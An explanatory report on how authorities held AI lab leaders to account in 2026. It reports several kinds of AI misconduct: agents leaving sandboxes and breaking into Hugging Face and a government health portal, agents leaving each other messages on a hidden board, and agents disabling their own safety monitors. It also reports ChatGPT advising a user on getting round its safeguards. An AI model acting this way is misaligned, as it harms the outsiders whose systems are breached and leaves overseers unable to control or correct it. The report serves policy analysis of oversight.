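# Holding Senior Managers of AI Labs to Account After Repeated Safety Failures

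## What does it mean to hold an AI lab's leaders to account for repeated failures?

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Much of their work now goes into agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In 2026, agents at both companies got out of the closed environments where staff were training or testing them and into outsiders' computer systems, including a government health portal. This happened more than once. Ministers, legislators, regulators and prosecutors then turned their attention to the people who run the labs.

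Holding an AI lab's leaders to account means making them answer for how the company handles safety, and having some way to act if the answer is poor. The second part is easy to overlook. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his evidence to an Australian inquiry with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An apology is an answer, but it may not lead to any change inside the company.

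"Leaders" here means senior managers with a say over the company's budget, schedule, staffing or decisions to stop work, whatever their job titles. The chief executive and the head of research qualify. A head of communications probably doesn't, even if he or she represents the company well at committee hearings.

Personal accountability means legal or professional consequences for a named individual, separate from whatever happens to the firm. An authority can also pursue the company without pursuing the person, as two American lawsuits show. Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms to ChatGPT users, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California sued in November over the agents' break-ins, but did not name Altman as a defendant. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for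 Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two OpenAI entities and a hundred unnamed "Does", placeholders that let a plaintiff add parties later.

### Who can call executives in

"Calling in" is a loose term for asking or ordering named leaders to explain themselves to an authority. It covers anything from a letter that the recipient may ignore to a summons, which is a legally enforceable call to appear. Newspapers often write that a committee "summoned" an executive it had only invited, so it helps to check who sent the request and what they could have done if the executive refused.

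A regulator has standing legal powers over how companies behave. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has taken on this role for AI labs. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

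Ministers rely mostly on political pressure. Singapore's K. Shanmugam said that month that his country and others had asked the major labs to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI welcomed the idea but did not commit to a timeline, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. That is about what one should expect when a request has no means of enforcement yet, though a minister who can change the law or close a market has leverage beyond the letter itself.

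Parliamentary committees usually invite witnesses first and compel them to attend only if necessary. A House of Commons committee published letters in September inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a session on AI security, according to the UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). In December, the US Senate Banking Committee approved a subpoena for the Secretary of Commerce that would take effect only if he failed to appear on the agreed date, according to the Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling*. The same approach would work for an AI executive.

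The force of a letter from Congress also depends on who signs it. On 9 September two senators wrote separately to Altman. Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee, asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, while Richard Blumenthal, from the minority party, asked for answers, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Blumenthal's party takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and with them the power to subpoena (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If he sent the same letter that February, it would carry the threat of a subpoena.

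Prosecutors, including American state attorneys general, are trying to hold AI labs to account in court. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April and later brought a civil suit. California's, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in the autumn and sued it on 16 November. His experience suggests that it is easier to legally compel a company to reply than to make it provide useful information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on who is right.

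### Safety culture, and why authorities go to the top

These authorities often say they want to change "culture". The California Attorney General, for example, blames the July break-in on a culture inside OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The term has a technical meaning from the nuclear industry. In its 2011 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit together to putting safety ahead of competing goals, to protect people and the environment.

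The important words in the definition are "competing goals". Companies readily support safety when it conflicts with nothing else, so their culture shows in what people do when a test is late, a rival has just released something and an odd log entry would take two days to investigate. A written policy is weak evidence of that culture, since staff may not follow it, and it is hard for an inspector to observe the culture itself. The definition also explicitly includes leaders in the commitment.

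After an agent escapes, an engineer can close the security hole, but she cannot decide how much of the company's computing power goes to monitoring agents and how much to training new ones. After the July break-in, OpenAI promised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) to put significantly more computing power into monitoring. Only someone with authority over the budget could make that promise.

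An individual employee can't move a deadline or decide staffing, because management controls both. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired an internal service that agents had been misusing, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. Waiting to find out would have delayed the tests. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that OpenAI has since arranged for researchers and security engineers to be paged automatically when a model does something dangerous, which requires someone to be on duty to respond.

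Senior managers are also responsible for setting rules on who may halt an expensive training run and how much evidence they need. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got out during a training run. According to California's account, reported by IBTimes UK in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company detected this within minutes, but nothing halted the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

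Reporting comes last in this chain and may matter most. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages on a message board. The people who led the response in July did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

Senior managers are partly responsible when news of failures doesn't reach them, because they decide which channels exist and what happens to the people who use them. Still, a chief executive who never heard the news may have had nothing to act on, and questioning him in public will then produce little more than contrition. A stronger concern is that chief executives can promise anything. An authority therefore needs a corrective action plan, a written list of changes with an owner and a date for each. It also has to check whether the company made the changes, whether they still operate and whether they removed the cause. These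 checks verify the changes only if the company did not choose all the evidence.

### Persuasion first, sanctions later

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the standard answer to how hard a regulator should push, and when. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the company by explaining the problem and asking for a plan. If that fails, the regulator escalates to a formal warning, then civil penalties, then criminal ones, then suspending the company's licence, and finally revoking it. The pyramid is widest at the base because most cases should end near there.

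The reasoning comes from a repeated game between a company and its regulator. In each encounter, the company can comply or evade, and the regulator can be lenient or strict. The company saves money by evading a lenient regulator, while the regulator does better to be strict with a company that evades. If each expects the worst of the other, the company evades and the regulator punishes it, which leaves both worse off than compliance and leniency would. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the two sides can get out of it if they meet repeatedly. The regulator starts out cooperative, punishes the company when it evades, and eases off when it complies again. A company that cares enough about its future dealings with the regulator then does better by complying.

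Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the same company, and often the same meeting, includes people who care about the law, people who care about doing right and people who care about money. Well-disposed people start fighting a regulator in court if it punishes them first, but a regulator that only ever persuades teaches the calculating ones that nothing will happen. A severe sanction, kept as a last resort and rarely used, gives companies a reason to listen when the regulator tries persuasion first.

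The scheme has two problems when applied to AI labs. The regulator must be able to tell evasion from compliance, but for now it learns of many failures only when the lab reports them. The scheme also assumes that one authority can use every level of the pyramid, whereas in 2026 different bodies held different levels. A senator could write to a lab, the FTC could demand documents and a state could sue. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the European Union has been able since August to order a model withdrawn from its market. That power is close to the top of the pyramid. A hold point, a stage that a company may not pass until an authority is satisfied, would be a useful middle level because companies in a race would feel the delay more than most fines.

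California comes closest to an example of a single authority escalating from persuasion to sanctions. In September 2025, Attorney General Bonta met Altman and other OpenAI leaders and came away "encouraged", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later, after an investigation and subpoenas, he sued. The suit doesn't show that persuasion failed, though, because the 2025 talks were about children using chatbots and the suit is about agents breaking into computers.

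### What happened in 2026

The core of the record is four events, three of them at OpenAI. In each of those three, an agent left its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the outside world, or otherwise reached systems it had no permission to use. The fourth event is Anthropic's disclosure of three separate break-ins at the end of July, which Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*.

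| Date | What happened | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent reached non-public statistics on an Australian Medicare portal; OpenAI says it accessed no personal health records | OpenAI learnt of it in August and emailed the government on 10 September | The Straits Times |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | OpenAI, IBTimes UK |
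| Late July (date of disclosure) | Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations | Anthropic announced it | Mousicos |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI detected it within minutes, by California's account | IBTimes UK |

Anthropic found a fourth case in September, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. On 3 and 6 October, two OpenAI agents working on internal coding jobs disabled or removed tools meant to catch misbehaviour, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*.

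Nobody disputes that both companies had repeated incidents. A repeat failure is a stronger charge. To prove it, one must show that the underlying cause of an incident was known, that the company then committed to fixing it, and that a later incident had the same cause.

The Medicare case does not count as a repeat failure because the agent got in on 18 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and before OpenAI had publicly promised to tighten its sandboxes. The slow notification was a separate failure. Kwon has since told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI will notify affected parties at once, so if it delayed by several weeks again, it would be hard to dispute that this was a repeat failure.

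It is harder to say whether the events just before the July break-in count as a repeated failure. Agents first reached the internet through an internal OpenAI service on 26 May. In July the same service failed under the load of agent activity. The security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents were back on the internet through that service, by a new route, and had started a new message board. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board, so they had fixed a smaller problem. The verdict could change if OpenAI had already barred the agents' access in May, but accounts differ on whether it did. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* says it did, which would make July a failed fix. OpenAI wrote only that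 a team had observed "disallowed internet access" in May, which may just mean that somebody noticed agents breaking a rule. The company does concede that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Metz and Stone reported.

The escape of 20 September fits the definition best. OpenAI had announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring on 26 August, but an agent escaped again less than four weeks later. Detection had improved, though, taking minutes rather than the week or more it took in July, and the exact flaw may have been new.

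Most disputes about repeat failure will be about that last point, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the cause. A broader description makes a common cause easier to find but harder to prove. If the cause is a particular software flaw, hardly anything in 2026 was a repeat. If it is sandboxes too weak for the agents inside them, the July and September incidents match. If it is a culture that prizes speed, as California alleges, then all the incidents match, including the October episodes, for which OpenAI says it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation".

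OpenAI's defence is also general. Its spokesman says that California has singled the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified. Anthropic's incidents give him some support, though less than it seems. They came from configuration errors that left a way to the internet open while the models had been told they were in a simulation, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to get out, as a manager at the security firm Forescout notes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Anthropic's first three cases, disclosed together, do not show a failed fix. The fourth would show one only if it happened after Anthropic had acted on the others, not if it was an older case found late. Even if every lab's agents do try to get out, that would not explain why a warning in May failed to reach the people who needed it in July.

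The public record can show that incidents recurred, in what order, and in OpenAI's case that one followed an announced set of fixes. It cannot yet show that they had a single cause, let alone a cultural one. A case against senior managers would depend on facts such as what Altman or the head of research knew in May. Manifold Security, which sells AI security and so has an interest in the subject, examined 59 publicly reported incidents of agents doing unintended harm and found that 24% came with a full account of the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Many other incidents never become public. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported 27 of those cases when the state sued. Anyone trying to find out whether the cases share a cause would have to get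 details of the other fifty or so from OpenAI.

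## What can the law require of an AI lab's executives?

Most of the laws that applied to AI labs at the end of 2026 imposed duties on the company. An authority could demand documents, and in Europe it could examine a model or keep it off the market, but it could rarely make the chief executive answer in person. The exceptions came mostly from laws written for other areas, such as social media or the stock market.

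### The European Union's powers, in order

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on the most capable ones because of their "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office.

The mildest step is a structured dialogue between the AI Office and the company. The Act allows one before each stronger step but never requires it, so the company can't insist on talking first.

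The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request for information to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The people who legally represent the company must reply on its behalf. They may have lawyers do this, but the company remains responsible for any errors. The Commission therefore can't insist that the head of research answer the questions herself.

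If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office appoint independent experts and ask for source code. In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules that extend access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also make the company stop logging the evaluators' activity, so that staff can't see what the evaluators are testing.

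Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that refuses. If a company offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. If the company then breaks those commitments, the Commission can reopen fining proceedings that it has closed. This may be the Act's most useful provision for a regulator dealing with repeat failures, because it makes a company's promises enforceable.

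Fines come last, and the European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% maximum therefore applies once turnover passes €500 million. The company pays the fine, and only if the Commission finds that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. That list doesn't include earlier violations, although they would presumably help to show negligence. The company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings in writing, in no more than 50 pages. The July rules do not provide for an interview with an executive at any stage.

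In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. This comes close to a hold point, but it applies only to the European market, so a lab could go on training the same model in California.

The AI Office can also inspect premises, but only when it supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company has built on its own model. That power comes from amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

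### How the Commission has used them

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Article 91, which covers models, does not let providers ignore these requests. The title could suggest otherwise, because the July amendments let a company ignore a "simple request" about an AI system, provided that any answer it does give is correct.

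The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had asked companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. After the companies replied, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about the break-ins on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that both had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

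According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission's new questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The last question matters most here because it concerns follow-through. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, and its sources date the questions to October. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than three months after the first requests, the Commission was still on the second step, although headlines had referred to an EU investigation since October.

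It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, and the agents escaped during training and testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

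That is a bold reading, since a company whose model escapes has not thereby put it on sale. Bloomberg's sources describe a narrower argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument looks easier to defend if the lab already sells the escaped model, or a closely related one, in Europe, because the lab would already have had a duty to assess the risks. For a model that never reached the market, the Commission may have to win the broader argument in court.

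### What the Code of Practice asks of managers

The AI Act doesn't specify how a company should divide responsibility for safety. But under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues oversaw, a company should decide who oversees its handling of systemic risk, who manages the risks day to day, who monitors that work and who checks that all of it is adequate. It can do this by giving oversight to a board committee, day-to-day management to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, and monitoring to an executive who doesn't run that part of the business, such as a chief risk officer.

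This helps an authority work out whom to call in. It could ask who held each job when an agent escaped, and whether the monitor had warned anyone. But the Code sets no penalty for the person in the job, and companies may decline to sign it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, but Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

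The Code's section on risk culture requires signatories to let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep channels open for raising concerns, and give risk teams enough resources. Signatories must also keep those teams independent and reward them for estimating risks correctly, which rules out a bonus that depends on the launch date. An inspector could check for the channels and the bonus scheme quite easily, but it is harder to tell whether staff are afraid to use the channels.

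Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. As Kodama and Chen explain, the reports must include a root cause analysis and a list of corrective measures. A regulator with three such reports could compare the causes and check whether the lab made the second set of fixes, but it would still be relying on the lab's own account. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, European civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

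### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules, including a duty to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

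The state enforces promises that the company itself writes, so much depends on how precise they are. The attorney general can measure whether a lab kept a commitment to halt a training run within ten minutes of an alarm, but has very little to measure if the lab committed only to "appropriate monitoring".

SB 53 covers a lab's internal use of its own models, which European law may not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. They must also give staff who work on risk an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must bring those reports to the attention of company leaders, which would make it harder for a chief executive to claim not to have known.

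The law defines a reportable incident narrowly. As Kodama and Chen set out, loss of control counts if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception counts if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls. Misbehaviour in a test designed to provoke deception doesn't count. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might therefore not be reportable. A lab has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are at risk.

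SB 53 gives the state no way to halt a model's development. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, with penalties of up to 30% of the cost of the computing power, according to Wharton's *SB 53*. The governor vetoed it. California can still sue under its general laws, as it did in November, and ask a court to order changes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act is unusual among these laws in setting a higher fine for later violations. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and a far smaller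 share for the leading labs.

### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

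The commitment could still have some effect. A board committee makes particular directors responsible for asking about safety, and an auditor may create records that a later investigation can demand. American consumer law also bars companies from deceiving the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor would be taking a legal risk. But if it openly dropped the commitment, it would probably face only bad publicity.

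In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced models, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. His request suggests that the Accord had not already given the government that power.

### Naming a manager: the UK's Online Safety Act

Unlike any of the AI laws above, the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 can make a named senior manager criminally liable when a company commits an offence. When the regulator, Ofcom, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it can face up to two years in prison. During an investigation, Ofcom can also require officers and employees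 to attend an interview and answer questions.

This liability covers only how the company answers the regulator, so a manager who truthfully reports a disastrous safety record commits no offence under it. The Act also applies to services where people share or search for content. That may include a chatbot that searches the web, but the Act's safety duties don't address harms such as an agent breaking into a hosting company during a test. For AI labs, it is mostly useful as a template for new law. Banking and workplace safety offer better evidence on whether the threat of prosecution improves safety.

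### When a parliament can compel a witness

A parliament can compel a witness to appear if it has the legal power to order attendance, can punish refusal, and has jurisdiction over the witness. The US Congress meets all three conditions for most AI executives. A committee can subpoena an executive, and if the executive defies the subpoena, the full House or Senate can refer the case to prosecutors as contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But the prosecutors are part of the executive branch and may decline to bring charges.

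Individual members have no such power. In September, OpenAI answered questions from two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, but did not provide the logs of the July break-in, Constantin reported.

In Britain, most select committees can send for "persons, papers and records", but the House of Commons has few remaining ways to punish a refusal. It last fined anyone in 1666. When the political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to give evidence to a committee in 2018, the House formally admonished him, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

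Executives abroad are harder still to reach, because a summons has no force outside the country that issues it. Courts can often ask foreign courts for help in obtaining evidence, but parliamentary committees generally cannot. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018, and all it could do was threaten to summon him the next time he entered the country. The committee had more success that November with Ted Kramer, the founder of an American software company, who was in London with internal Facebook documents and handed them over when the committee ordered him to.

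Most AI labs base their senior managers in California, so a parliamentary committee in London or Canberra that wants them to testify usually depends on their goodwill or on the company's wish to keep doing business in the country. The committee can compel staff at a local office to testify, but they may not know why a training run in San Francisco continued for two hours after an alarm.

### Does a stock-market listing make executives personally responsible?

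Anthropic became a public company in mid-November 2026, which brings personal duties for its top executives. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything important, and that they have assessed the company's system for getting such information to them. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they did so wilfully.

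The certificate covers what the company tells investors, not whether its models are safe or its sandboxes work. But if a series of escapes threatened a large part of the company's revenue, its reports would have to reflect that, and the officers would need a system for learning of such threats. The duty falls on Amodei and his finance chief. The head of research doesn't sign the certificate, despite possibly knowing more about the agents, and the requirement doesn't apply to a lab that stays private.

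### The powers compared

| Regime | Who can be compelled | Is an individual named? | Who pays the penalty | Can work be stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company, through its representatives or lawyers | No | The company: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A model can be kept off the EU market; no express power over training |
| California SB 53 | The company | No | The company: up to $1 million per violation | No, though a court might order it under other laws |
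| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | No | The company: up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | The company, its officers and staff | Yes, if Ofcom asks | The company; the named manager can be prosecuted | A court can restrict a service in the UK, but not training |
| White House Accord | Nobody | No | Nobody | No |
| Parliamentary summons | A witness within the country | Yes | The witness, though rarely | No |
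| US securities law | A listed company and its two certifying officers | Yes | The company, the officers or both | No |

### A third incident in six months

Suppose a lab's agents escape in August and October 2026, and the lab announces fixes each time. In January 2027, an agent gets out of a training run and copies customer data from a software company in Germany. Nobody is hurt. The lab has signed the Code of Practice and sells an earlier version of the same model in Europe.

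The AI Office should be the first to hear about the incident, within five days if the lab treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach. It can compare the three root-cause reports and ask why the October fixes failed. If the lab's lawyers reply that the Act doesn't cover a model in training, the AI Office will have to argue that the lab assessed its risks badly. The Commission has a much stronger case if it made the October promises binding, because it can then point to a broken commitment. It could also try to keep the new model off the European market until the lab shows that the fixes work, though it would need initial evidence of a violation. None of this requires the executives to appear in person.

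In California, the lab may have nothing to report unless the agent deceived its developer to get past the controls. The attorney general would compare what happened with the lab's published framework. If the lab promised there that runs would halt automatically and this one didn't, he could seek up to $1 million for that violation, and perhaps more if he could show several.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would apply if the escape met the state's definition of an incident. The $3 million maximum fine applies only if the lab has violated the RAISE Act before. An escape isn't in itself a violation, so a lab that had many escapes but reported each one on time might never face the higher fine. The August and October escapes couldn't count towards it because the law wasn't yet in force.

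The Accord's auditor might criticise the lab, and the board committee could demand changes, but no official could make the auditor or the committee act. British ministers would probably find that the Online Safety Act didn't apply, and a Commons committee would again have to rely on an invitation. A committee of the US Congress could subpoena the chief executive and ask what he knew after the October escape. If the lab were listed, he and the finance chief would also have to decide, before signing the next report, whether investors needed to know about the third escape.

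## What happened when governments called AI executives in during 2026?

In 2026, governments that wanted to hear from the people who run AI labs mostly sent letters and invitations, so the companies could choose who represented them. They usually kept their chief executives away from public hearings.

### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Ten days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan.

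Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, contacted OpenAI that weekend and arranged a meeting in Ottawa for Tuesday 24 February. He expected its top safety staff to explain how they decide which cases to pass to the police, according to Castanet's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says*. A Canadian minister can't compel anyone to attend a meeting, but Solomon could propose a law, and he said that all options were on the table.

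OpenAI sent senior staff, but Solomon said ministers left disappointed because the company offered no "concrete changes". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter with four commitments. OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and experts on its criteria for referring users to the police, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces. It would also point distressed users to local helplines and get better at catching banned users who open new accounts. Van Rootselaar had done this, and OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public.

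The most important change in the letter came before the meeting. Over the previous months, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company would consider telling the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the shooter's account under the new criteria. But she described the police contacts as "per the request of the Ministers". Companies seldom credited a government meeting with a specific change in 2026, so her statement is unusually good evidence that the meeting had an effect.

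Solomon replied that he hadn't seen a detailed plan, and he spoke to Altman by video on 4 March. Solomon said Altman agreed to several measures that went beyond the letter. OpenAI would give the government a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users, and would consider how to involve Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in reviewing difficult cases. It would also review accounts it had already flagged and report any that met the new criteria, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

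That last promise could have uncovered other threats that the company had missed. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the call in general terms and did not confirm the promise when asked about it. The call was private, so the public has only the minister's word for what Altman agreed to.

On 10 April, Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute, a government research body, had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute does not appear to have published the report. *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon also planned to question other AI companies operating in Canada, but it's unclear what came of that.

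Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The magazine Mother Jones then reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its own safeguards. Seven months after the first meeting, Ottawa said OpenAI faced "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). OpenAI has since lost a court bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

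Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, got more precise commitments from OpenAI in the same year. He and three provincial counterparts found that the company had broken privacy laws when training its models. OpenAI agreed that within three months it would add a notice about the use of chats for training, and within six months it would improve its data export tools and confirm to the commissioners that it had protected its retired datasets, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. Solomon announced no such deadlines, but he got a letter within a week of the first news report, whereas Dufresne had opened his investigation in 2023.

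### Australia's two inquiries

On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. Two parliamentary inquiries then sought evidence from the labs, though press reports sometimes treat them as one.

An Australian Senate inquiry, chaired by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, was examining how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. It asked Altman and Amodei in writing to appear in Canberra on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Hanson-Young said they "must front up", but the written requests did not oblige them to. It is unclear whether either company sent anyone.

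The other inquiry belongs to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which has members from both houses. Parliament set up the committee on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*), before the public knew about the Medicare breach. It held its first day of hearings in Sydney on 6 October.

Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, from the United States. Kwon's seniority suggested that OpenAI took the matter seriously, but Altman's absence reduced the coverage, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, and its special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, gave evidence by video link.

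Kwon said the warning was late because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter, he said, so they wrote to technical counterparts instead of ministers. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

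Kwon and his company made these commitments around the hearing:

- OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately, even when it has only partial information, and send them regular updates.
- It will use the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear about an incident.
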